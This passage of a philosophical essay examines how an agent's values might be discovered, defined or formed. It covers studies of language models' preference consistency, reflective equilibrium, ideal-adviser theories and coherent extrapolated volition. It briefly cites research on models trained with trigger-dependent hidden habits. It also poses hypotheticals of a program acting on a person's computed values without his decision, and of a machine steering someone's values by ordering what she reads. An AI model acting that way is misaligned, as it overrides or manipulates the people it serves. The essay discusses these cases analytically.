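where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest, cycles turned up in under 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled.

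This order is notable because nobody had deliberately trained the models to have a utility function. But the students' wine prices were orderly too, and the test handles preference gaps poorly because a model that must pick one outcome can't answer that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. It might instead have a preference gap, which the small-improvement test could reveal.

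In *Randomness, Not Representation*, also from 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how well models' answers hold up when the format changes in surveys that researchers use to decide which human cultures a model's values resemble. The answers of leading models, including GPT-4o, varied considerably with the way the questions were presented, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. This is compatible with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have a consistent ranking under one format and a different consistent ranking under another, just as longer poetry readings were worth more to one group of students and less to the other.

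Stated and revealed preferences can also differ. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Zhuojun Gu and colleagues compared the general principles that models favoured with the options they picked in concrete scenarios, and found that a minor change to a prompt could often reverse the choice. Some of these mismatches may not be real inconsistencies, because a scenario contains details that a general principle leaves out. Sen's guest, for example, can take the medium apple without contradicting her liking for large ones. Reversals caused by irrelevant changes in wording are harder to explain this way.

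Results are more favourable in tests where the researchers know the right answer because they trained the behaviour into the model. For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on examples of choosing a gamble over a safe option, none of which described the choice as risky. When they then asked the model about its attitude to risk, it used words such as "bold". A model they had trained to write insecure computer code likewise reported that it did so. Other models had a habit that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had such a habit, but they could not normally state the trigger.

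So a model can accurately describe a disposition that its training examples never named. How it arrives at the description is less clear. It might draw on some internal representation of its own behaviour. Or the training might have pushed it towards risk in general, including the words that risk-takers use about themselves, without its using any such representation. In either case the disposition was strong and simple, and we can't tell from a report of boldness how the model would rank two outcomes it had never encountered. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and if consistency keeps rising with size, newer models may give more consistent answers.

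### Where the answers hold

People's answers were most stable when one option was better in every way that mattered to them. They priced the better wine above the worse one and asked for more money to listen to more noise. Their answers changed when they had to weigh unlike things, such as wine against money, poetry against free time, or a salary against a commute. An agent with several utility functions would behave the same way if those functions all ranked the better wine higher but differed on whether poetry was better than free time.

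A steady answer is weak evidence that someone had a preference before being asked. The shopper who agreed to pay $25 for ordinary wine may keep valuing it at more than $25 as long as she remembers agreeing, and people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face later chose it. A better test is to ask about the same thing in a different way. Someone who wants to know whether she would enjoy the poetry reading could ask herself one day what she would pay to go, and on another day what someone would have to pay her. If she wants to go after the first question but not after the second, she probably had no preference to report.

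## Whether reflective equilibrium can settle what an agent values

A person whose answers conflict can keep thinking about them until they fit together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this habit into a method in 1955 to explain how people can justify rules of reasoning, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). People give up a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend principles of justice. A person reaches this equilibrium by adjusting her particular judgments and general principles until they agree.

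According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started only from considered judgments, which a person makes without hesitation when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Excluding hesitant judgments can do harm. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If he discards his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

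Rawls's conditions suit questions of justice better than questions about what someone wants. A judge should have no stake in the verdict, but a person choosing her own lunch always has a stake in the choice. The conditions would exclude what Joe judges when he is hungry at the counter and admit what he judges when he looks in the mirror with regret. That would settle the dispute between Hausman and his critics before Joe had begun to reflect.

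### Three judgments about a suit

Suppose that Joe holds three views. It would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit. It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. And nothing morally relevant separates the two cases. (The drowning child comes from an argument about famine relief that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972.)

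Joe thinks that he may not let the child drown, that he may buy the suit, and that nothing relevant separates the two cases. These views can't all be right, because cases that don't differ in any relevant way deserve the same verdict. Any two of them are consistent, so he could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of the three. Consistency alone doesn't give him a reason to give up one rather than another.

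To choose among them, Joe has to bring in something else, such as how sure he is of each view. If he is surer that letting the child drown is wrong than he is of almost anything else, two outcomes remain. He might then look for a difference between the cases and test it on new ones. Being the only person at the pond can't be the difference if he thinks it would still be wrong to walk away while ten other adults stood there doing nothing. Distance also looks doubtful if he thinks it would be wrong to refuse to give the price of a suit to save a distant child he sees in danger on a screen. He would then have a reason to stop thinking that buying the suit is permissible.

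But the same reasoning applies to his next suit and to his holidays. If he is very sure that he may sometimes take a holiday, he has a reason to look harder for a difference. Someone else could start with the same three views but hold them with different strengths, or think of other cases, and end up with different views.

If Joe only tidies his initial judgments and finds principles to match, he reaches a narrow equilibrium. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's distinction in 1979, preferred a wide equilibrium, which also requires Joe to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. He might learn from psychology that people respond much more strongly to a victim they can see, and wonder whether this explains his calm about distant children. Daniels required such theories to have some independent support. If Joe believed the psychology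 only because it counted against buying suits, it would add nothing to the judgments he already had. A complete wide equilibrium would require considering every plausible principle and every argument for it, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it.

### Scoring how well things fit

This account leaves vague how well judgments and principles must fit. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) replaces the metaphor with a formula. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a fixed set of arguments showing which sentences imply which. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and her theory, T, is a set of principles from the same list. The theory must be consistent. Her commitments may conflict, as Joe's do, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation.

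The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

- Account, A, measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. It falls for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and falls less for each implication that the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity, S, is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness, F, measures how much of her initial commitments, C₀, she has kept. It falls for each one she drops or denies, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

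The overall score is

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀),

where the three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each measure has the form 1 − x². For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or denied, divided by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For account, x is the total of the penalties divided by the same number, with a penalty of 1 for an unmatched commitment and 0.3 for an unaccepted implication. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, so a theory with a single principle always scores 1.

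A simulated person keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score, Z. She then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither step changes anything. She always stops eventually, because Z never falls and the list of options is finite.

Joe's case shows what the formula can and can't do. Suppose he considers three principles, each of which rejects one of his judgments.

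| Principle | What it keeps | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People must give up the price of a suit to save any child, near or far | Letting the near child drown is wrong; the cases don't differ | Buying the suit is permissible |
| People must do this only for a child nearby | Letting the near child drown is wrong; buying the suit is permissible | The cases don't differ |
| People never have to do this, near or far | Buying the suit is permissible; the cases don't differ | Letting the near child drown is wrong |

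With three judgments and three principles, the list has six sentences. If Joe adopts any one principle and accepts everything it implies, he scores 1 for account and 1 for systematicity. He has denied one initial commitment, so his faithfulness is 1 − (1/6)², or about 0.97. These scores are the same whichever principle he adopts, so the three outcomes tie. They are the best available only if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has more, Joe scores higher by adopting one of the principles and keeping the judgment it rejects, even though the two contradict each other.

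A fourth judgment can break the tie. If Joe also thinks it would be wrong to refuse the price of a suit to the distant child on the screen, the strictest principle still conflicts with only one of his judgments, while each of the others now conflicts with two. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), the strictest principle then ranks first. But if his fourth judgment is instead that he may spend the price of a suit on a holiday, the strictest principle ranks last and the other two tie.

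Joe's judgment about the holiday is hardly different from his judgment about the suit. If he listed ten luxuries, the formula would count ten objections to the strict principle, much as a travel agent could change the traveller's best-fitting ranking by asking about the same pair of cities repeatedly. The formula also gives his certainty about the drowning child the same weight as his mild opinion about suits. Beisbart and colleagues left out weights for individual commitments to keep the model simple, and say they would be easy to add, but someone would still have to decide when two judgments are really the same one.

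### What the simulations found

In the paper's main example, which has seven sentences, some different starting points lead to the same end. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. A person who starts by accepting 3, 4 and 5 ends with sentence 1 as her only principle. She also ends there if she starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5, although 2 conflicts with 4, or if she starts with 3, 4, 5, 7 and the negation of 6.

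But a person who starts with sentences 3 to 7 can end with either principle. Both outcomes score about 0.992, and the choice between them is random. The two outcomes agree only on sentence 5, which she accepts in both. So the same starting point and weights can lead to different results.

On the way to sentence 2, she also gives up sentence 3, which conflicts with nothing she still accepts. She first keeps it as a second principle, then drops it because one principle is more systematic than two, and finally removes it from her commitments because her theory no longer implies it. Removing it altogether raises her score from about 0.987 to 0.992. If systematicity had less than three times the weight of faithfulness, she would have scored higher by keeping it. This matters a good deal if the commitments are supposed to express what she values. People can care about a place or a piece of music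 for reasons unrelated to anything else they care about, and a method that removes such attachments to make a theory more systematic is a poor way to find out what people value.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the example from 500 random sets of initial commitments. About 95% of the end points had the highest score available, and when they varied the weights instead, 88% did. Because Z increases with faithfulness to a person's own starting point, two people can both reach the highest score available to them and still disagree, so these figures are not evidence of agreement.

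A larger test gave less clear-cut results. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants across 576,000 set-ups, which differed in the arguments linking the sentences, the initial commitments and the weights. The figures in their chapter *Consistency* imply an average of about five equally good best states per set-up for the original model, though a few set-ups with many ties could account for much of that. According to the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, 76% of the original model's distinct end points were best states, but its step-by-step process could reach only 49% of all best states.

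According to the chapter *Full RE States*, only 5% to 24% of the end points, depending on the variant, were equilibria in the strictest sense, in which the theory implies all of a person's commitments and nothing else. Contradictions also often survived. When the initial commitments were inconsistent, only 46% of the original model's end points were consistent. Reflection rarely introduced contradictions, however, since 96% of the end points were consistent when the initial commitments were.

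Whether a contradiction survives depends heavily on the weights. In the two variants that use 1 − x in place of 1 − x², the best states never contain a contradiction if account has more weight than faithfulness, and always keep an initial contradiction if faithfulness has more. The chapter *Introduction* points out that the original paper gave no reason for squaring x. The set-ups are small and random, with six to nine sentences each, so the percentages describe the model's behaviour and may be weak evidence of how often people reach agreement with themselves.

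*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which every member is certain to reach an equilibrium of her own. The community still has surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria.

### Finding, defining or forming values

Suppose Joe reflects for a month, settles on the strictest principle and stops buying suits. There are three ways to understand what happened. He may have found out that he had cared about distant children all along, in which case the equilibrium is evidence of values he already had. Or his values may be whatever he would accept in equilibrium. Or he may have cared about these children only vaguely before, and formed a new value by thinking about them.

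Anyone who uses Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to learn what a person wants has to choose between these views, because the standard objections to the method weaken each view to a different degree. Rawls himself didn't have to choose, since he was using it to defend principles of justice.

### When the starting judgments are bad

Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, objected that judgments with no independent support don't become credible by fitting together. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the objection in 2010 with a person who starts from the judgment that people are sometimes required to kill at random. He may follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and end with a coherent set of principles that includes that judgment.

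One reply is that a person can give up any of her initial commitments. Rawls called even his firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and Michael DePaul, who defends a radical version of the method, allows a person to abandon her old outlook entirely, as in a conversion. Beisbart and colleagues answer that the method is more or less conservative depending on how much weight it gives to faithfulness to initial commitments. But that weight can't sensibly fall to zero, because any single principle together with its implications would then count as a best state, whatever the person believed before. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments some presumption in their favour for a related reason, since people can also make their views coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Baumberger and Brun, who are sympathetic to her account, likewise argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*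 that equilibrium takes more than a coherent position.

Kelly and McGrath's remedy is to admit only judgments that a person is justified in making. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this because they think people should work out what counts as justified through reflection itself.

The random killer is a hard objection to answer if reflective equilibrium is meant to find moral truth. He is less of a problem if it is meant to find out what someone values, since he may really value what he says he does, and an accurate description of him would have to include that. Judgments that misreport the person are more damaging to this use of the method. In the choice-blindness experiment, for example, people accepted secretly reversed moral statements as their own. If someone began the process with such a statement as an initial commitment, faithfulness would favor keeping it.

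This undermines the equilibrium as evidence, because an error in the input can end up looking like a well-supported value. Someone who thinks that equilibrium constitutes her values can deny that there was an earlier fact about them to get wrong, but she then has to accept that a conjuring trick may help determine what she cares about, which seems worse. If the process forms new values, the trick is less of a problem, because she might be glad of the value she ended with even though it began with a mistake.

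### Who chooses the weights

Joe's result depends on how much weight he gives to account, systematicity and faithfulness, and it isn't obvious what would make one choice of weights correct. Beisbart and colleagues list several possibilities without settling on one. The method itself might require particular weights, or the weights might depend on the topic. Each person might also set her own, though they admit this could make the method seem arbitrary.

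They also prove that if two sets of weights pick out exactly the same best states, so does every mixture of the two. Z is a weighted sum, so a state that beats a rival under both sets also beats it under any mixture of them. If Joe is unsure of the weights within some range, he can therefore try the extremes, and if they all give the same best states, he doesn't need exact weights.

If different weights lead an agent to different equilibria, the problem is worst for the view that equilibrium constitutes his values. Two sets of weights would then give him two different sets of values, and no further fact about him would decide between them. He could choose the weights himself, but he may be just as unsettled about that choice, and making it by further reflection starts a regress. If equilibrium is only evidence of his values, there is at least a right answer, because the best weights are those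 that most reliably recover what he already valued. But nobody has an independent record of his values to check the weights against, so the weights play the same role as the normative assumptions an observer needs to infer goals from behaviour.

The weight that reflective equilibrium gives to systematicity needs the most defence. Scientists can test whether simple theories predict better than complicated ones, but a person has no comparable reason to expect her values to be few. Natural selection and upbringing could easily have left her with many unrelated ones. Principles do help her with cases she hasn't met, which is a good reason to want some when she is deciding how to live, but a much weaker reason to think she already had them. So the appeal to simplicity works best for someone who accepts that she is partly forming her values and who wants them to be few enough to apply.

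### More than one place to stop

Critics often complain that different people reach different equilibria. A more serious problem for settling what one person values is that she could reach several different equilibria herself, as the person who started with sentences 3 to 7 could.

She can look for what the equilibria share. Both of hers contain sentence 5, so her accepting it doesn't depend on a random choice. If Joe could settle on either of the principles that protect the near child, he would think it wrong to let that child drown whichever he chose, but his view of buying the suit would remain open. This treats his equilibria like the traveller's several utility functions. It helps less when the equilibria share almost nothing, and it requires Joe to have looked at enough of them. In the simulations, even the complete set of routes from one starting point missed about half of the best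 states.

If equilibria constitute Joe's values, the gap means there is no fact about whether he values a distant child's life above a suit. If they are only evidence of his values, he may still have a settled value that he hasn't found through reflection. Perhaps he felt guilty about suits but never put the feeling into words, so he never included it among his commitments. He would then have to look for the value in his feelings, because more work on the commitments he had already stated wouldn't reveal it.

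If he forms values by reflecting, it isn't a problem that he could reach several equilibria, since he may have had several good ways to go on. But his new principle may fade, as the shift in the students' ratings of job offers mostly did. If it lasts, and he would also have reached it by starting from the holiday case instead of the pond case, he has some reason to say that he already cared about distant children. If he would have ended up defending the suit instead, he can still keep the principle and live by it, but he would be wrong to say that he had discovered a value he already held.

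The difference matters most when somebody else does the reflecting. A program given Joe's three judgments could compute the best states, break the tie at random and start giving away his clothing budget. Even if its calculations contained no mistakes, Joe could correctly object that he had never decided the matter.

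## What a better-informed version of the agent would want

Joe could only reflect on the facts and arguments he happened to have. Perhaps a better guide to his values is what he would want if he knew more or thought more clearly. Philosophers call this idealisation. They specify a change to an agent and then ask what the agent would want after it.

"Would want" can mean two things. Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, considers someone who would spend rather than save if he became poor. If you ask him now, he says that he would save. Spending is what he would prefer once he was poor, and saving is what he now prefers for that situation. (He might also say that he would ask his personal accountant, but then he has simply misunderstood what being poor is like.)

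Armstrong is wary of relying on either preference. The man doesn't prefer spending now and may never do so. Whether he does may also depend on how he becomes poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and one bad investment could each leave him with a different attitude to money. But if someone ties up his savings to suit his present view, he may one day be poor and resent it.

What a better-informed version of a person would want is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean what she would want for herself or what she would want for the person who doesn't yet know what she knows. Thoma's fully informed person had no wish to read or learn, but she might still want her uninformed self to read.

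### Ideal advisers

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person depends on what an informed version of her would want for her ignorant self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the view as follows: x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x. Railton also required the informed self to make no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to her ends.

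Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" theories and counts versions by Rawls and Brandt among them. On these theories, the informed self knows what it would be like to live each life open to her, including lives that seem impossible to compare, and she comes to prefer one, or several that tie for best.

David Lewis proposed a variant in 1989. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that values are what people would be disposed to value if they imagined them as fully as possible. Michael Smith held that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do. This version of her also works on her desires until they fit together and support one another, and Smith expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires.

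Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, points out that these theories resemble a standard account of colour. On that account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person in certain conditions. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to Smith's version because a responsible agent has to appreciate moral reasons in light of many considerations, whereas a person can see that a lemon is yellow without weighing anything.

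In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for an extremely capable AI system. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would act only where most people's extrapolated wants agreed, so it might do nothing about pizza toppings. The idea can also apply to one person. A machine could extrapolate the traveller's wants from different ages and along different paths, then act for her only where the results agreed.

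As with reflective equilibrium, an agent could treat what her better-informed self would want as evidence of values she already has. She could instead hold that her values consist of whatever that self would want, even if nothing in her present state of mind corresponds to those wants.

It also matters how much of the agent the idealisation may change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at 6pm because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss the seven o'clock train. Correcting him changes his plan but not what he cares about. Some theorists require idealisation to preserve a person's fundamental values, while others let those values change too. The stricter rule is easy to apply to Clippy, whose goal is stored as a separate component. But nobody can check whether the traveller's informed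 self has kept her values without already knowing what they are.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

An adviser who ranks every life the traveller could lead has to know what each of them is like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* lays out the options Sobel considers. The adviser could study each life without living it, but some experiences may teach things that no description can. She could live the lives one after another, but she would remember the earlier ones, so a first love in a later life would not be much like a first love. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have a separate judgment from inside each life and need some way to weigh them if they conflicted.

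Rosati's version of the objection, as Norlin summarises it, is about character. Rosati contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between these lives means cultivating some sensibilities and stifling others, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

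Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. They might not apply to an adviser who knew everything the person herself could know. Gwern notes that Sobel also assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, and cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell that defends comparing lives in pairs and accepting a slightly imprecise ranking. A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that if some of a person's well-informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

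These replies are good enough for the traveller, who could take both holidays and remember both when comparing them. They help Katherine less, because an adviser who knew first-hand what life with a second child was like would probably love that child, and it is hard to see how she could then judge the choice as Katherine does now.

Removing someone's limitations may also remove the reasons she cares about things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. The traveller looks forward to a week with her brother partly because she rarely sees him, so an adviser with vivid memories of ten thousand such weeks might not see the appeal.

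Even a coherent adviser might want things that the actual person doesn't care about. A man who freely points out his friends' faults may lack the empathy to notice how much he hurts them. His adviser needs that empathy to be fully informed, so the adviser may want him to be tactful. Rosati thinks the man need not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not care that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order the pie. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

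In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers part of Rosati's case by counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among their present motives. That helps if the blunt man already wishes he were kinder, but if he doesn't, his adviser's wish for tact is no evidence of anything he values.

Shemmer adds the problem that an informed self's ability to communicate reliably limits what she can reasonably want for her ignorant self. She would not want her ignorant self to want something irrationally, so the ignorant self must have some way to come to want it rationally.

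### Why idealise at all

Loeb (1995) traces full-information theories to the intuitions that what is good for a person must be connected to what moves her, and that her motives improve when she knows the facts. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that the second intuition is hard to justify if one takes the first seriously.

His example is a watch. People keep its battery charged because they want the reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because every reading would be right. Subjectivists think that a person's wants determine what is valuable for her, as the reading would determine the time in this imagined case, so it is unclear why they should care how well informed those wants are.

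In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies to Enoch that subjectivists do have a reason to idealise. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. A subjectivist can say that she wants the marriage she pictures, which isn't available, and that informing her is the way to find out how she feels about the marriage she would actually have. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again asks why idealising subjectivists privilege some of a person's responses over others.

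Sobel's reason covers mistakes about what the options are, but idealisers usually want to correct much more. Carlsmith lists eight people whose wants seem to need correcting, and finds that basically only one of them, Alfred, has made a straightforward factual mistake. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Harriet, by contrast, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. She could learn everything about the colleague and still not know which of her two desires to keep.

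Enoch's objection has little force against someone who treats her informed self only as evidence. The woman who hated driving preferred San Francisco before her friend spoke, so an informed judgment could match a preference she already had. The woman torn between her brother and the coast, however, already knew everything relevant, so if an idealised version of her ranked the two, something other than information must have produced the ranking.

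### Choosing the procedure

Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealisation includes reading the novel, she will end up an egoist who believes she now sees more clearly, and if it doesn't, she will remain an altruist who believes she has escaped brainwashing. Carlsmith, who invented this case, considers three ways to decide which idealisation procedure counts and finds problems with all of them.

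The same procedure could apply to everyone, whatever they think of it. The obvious choice is to give the agent full information, which would leave them nothing to learn about the world. But that much information wouldn't fit in a human brain. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can explain only that the result is a bit like happiness, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The actual Carlsmith can't tell whether his enlarged self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. An ant given full information would also become a giant intellect, with little authority on what the ant had wanted.

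Full information can also leave conflicts between values unresolved, as SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit showed. To resolve them for Joe, someone would have to add rules, such as the weights used in reflective equilibrium or the voting system for a panel of simulated Joes. Joe would have no particular reason to accept rules that took no account of his attitudes.

Alternatively, the procedure could be the one the person already favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about holidays, trusting a cool head one day and her gut feeling the next. This approach also gives special authority to desires about other desires. Harriet's wish to lose her cruel desire would win because it is about another desire, even though both desires are hers. The approach also implies that the person could never be wrong about the procedure. Suppose the traveller settled on a method of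 reflection and then found that it would make her stop caring about her brother. She could reasonably doubt the method for that reason, but on this view she would have to stop caring about him.

To allow for such mistakes, one could use the procedure the traveller would choose if she were idealised. That is circular, because someone must first decide how to idealise her. A group that disagrees about which voting system is best has the same problem if it tries to decide by a vote under the best system. One could instead accept any procedure that people endorse after going through it, but far too many would qualify. For example, a skilled brainwasher could make the traveller want nothing but paperclips and also make her endorse the brainwashing.

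A more cautious plan is for the person to improve her judgment in small steps, approving each one before she takes it. She might get some sleep, then check her facts, then talk to people who disagree with her. This is sensible and would prevent sudden brainwashing, but small steps can add up to a change she might have rejected outright at the start. If the traveller will approve any change of 0.02 in the weight she gives to company, twenty changes in the same direction will take it from 0.5 to 0.9.

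She could add more checks, but it isn't clear when to stop. If ten copies of her should think about each step for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion years? Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

### Two books in two orders

Even if everyone agreed on the steps, their order could change the result. Suppose the traveller is choosing between a beach hotel, which scores 3 for comfort and 1 for adventure, and a walk between mountain huts, which scores 1 for comfort and 3 for adventure. If comfort has weight w and adventure has weight 1 − w, the hotel is worth 1 + 2w and the walk is worth 3 − 2w, so she prefers the hotel when w is above 0.5 and the walk when it is below.

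Her weight on comfort starts at 0.5. A book praising comfort moves it halfway from its current value to 1, and a book praising adventure moves it halfway to 0.

| Reading order | Weight after one book | Weight after both | Hotel | Huts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, then adventure | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Adventure, then comfort | 0.25 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

She has read the same two books in either case, but she chooses a different holiday. Rereading them doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating, her weight approaches 0.67 after each reading of the comfort book and 0.33 after each reading of the adventure book. Her choice still depends on which one she read last.

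If she had a settled weight and the books were evidence about it, careful reasoning would lead her to the same estimate in either order, because under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Any difference between the two results would be a flaw in how she responds to books, which she could correct. But if the books are forming the weight, there is no settled weight to correct towards. Averaging the two results gives 0.5, which is where she started.

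The order of questions affects people's answers to surveys. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in the United States. When interviewers asked first whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from America, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to report freely from the Soviet Union. When interviewers asked about the Americans first, 90% agreed, and 73% then agreed about the communists. If the two groups were alike, at least 37% of such people would have agreed about the communists in one order but not in the other. Armstrong supposes that most of them were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question made them think more about one of these. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was their real one.

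He therefore warns that if a person's values depend on the order of events, anyone who controls the order can steer them. Suppose a machine must satisfy whatever wants the traveller ends up with, and the mountain huts are full. The hotel will be worth 2.25 to her if she reads the comfort book last, but only 1.75 if she reads it first. The machine gets a better result by handing her the adventure book first, without lying or hiding anything.

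Armstrong thinks that unless some such events shape her values, they remain too unsettled for the machine to know what to do. There may be several safe ways to settle them, and choosing one is itself a value judgment. He gives the example of whether people's drunken behaviour shows their true values. He answers by asking whether you want it to, and adds that people will probably decide this while sober.

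### When the evidence comes apart

A designer can check an idealised answer against what people choose, say and regret only while these measures agree. Armstrong compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together there, so any one of them can be used to infer the rest. This no longer works when the town gets rain or a mild cloudy day. Similarly, in ordinary life people usually complain about what they regret and avoid it next time. But an AI could put them in situations unlike any they have known, where their choices, statements, regrets and extrapolated wants all conflict. The designer would then need a theory of what human values are to decide which to follow.

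Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether idealisation belongs on this list. He had in mind a version in which simulated people in an ideal environment try as hard as they can to work out the fundamental measure of human values. He saw no reason to expect their answer to be unrelated to that measure, and he doubted that anyone could do better if it were.

Armstrong replied that outsiders can already describe ways this could fail, such as social pressures that gradually twist the participants, so the outcome can't serve as a definition of human values. Another reader pointed out that the participants could foresee the same dangers and guard against them. Armstrong wasn't confident that they would notice in time, because they might already have altered themselves.

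Wei Dai's point is strong if there is a fact for the simulated people to find. If there isn't, more time to think gives them more chances to form new values, and two equally careful groups could end up with different values.

### What the idealised selves share

This may matter less than it seems, because the procedures might converge. The traveller's two books had a large effect because each moved her halfway. If she instead gave equal weight to her starting view and to every book, she would end at 0.5 in either order. But the result would still depend on which books the library stocked. Nine books in praise of comfort and one in praise of adventure would take her weight on comfort to about 0.86.

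Some people would bet on convergence anyway. They argue that an agent gains by deferring to the procedures if they agree, and loses nothing if they don't, because then no outcome is more correct than another. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that only people whose values are still unformed have nothing to lose. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she thinks is worth fighting for and get an arbitrary result.

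A better defence is to accept some vagueness, since a vague standard, such as the one for baldness, still has clear cases. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to maximise the amount of helium in the universe or eat as many bricks as possible. Devoting his life to eating bricks would therefore be a mistake for him, even if those selves agreed on little else. Likewise, if a week in an airport hotel scores 1 for comfort and 1 for adventure, the traveller prefers either of her two holidays to the hotel, whichever book she reads last.

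When the idealised selves disagree, an agent could go with the majority, but the result depends on which selves she counts. Suppose the traveller adds a second adventure book to her original two books, and it affects her as the first one does. She can now read the three in six orders. She chooses the hotel in the two orders that end with the comfort book, and the huts in the other four. If the extra book had praised comfort, the hotel would have won by four to two.

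A vote can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose Francene has three idealised selves, one for each way of repairing her cycle:

- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York
- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco

Two of the three prefer New York to San Francisco, two prefer San Francisco to Los Angeles, and two prefer Los Angeles to New York. A majority vote among them therefore restores the cycle that each of them had removed. A points system doesn't help either, because with two points for first place and one for second, every city gets three points.

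### Choosing whom to listen to

The actual person could instead consider her idealised selves and decide which one to trust. Idealisation has already corrected the factual mistakes, leaving her a choice among well-informed lives, so she can reasonably make it even though she is the least informed of them. But if this means only that her values depend on which self she would choose, the proposal doesn't settle what she values until she actually chooses, because she might choose differently depending on which self she met first.

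Carlsmith argues that even an agent with perfect knowledge would still have to decide what to do. Suppose that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. Then she should do whatever she would do in her present situation, but she hasn't yet decided what that is. She can't look to a better-informed self for the decision, because she is already fully informed.

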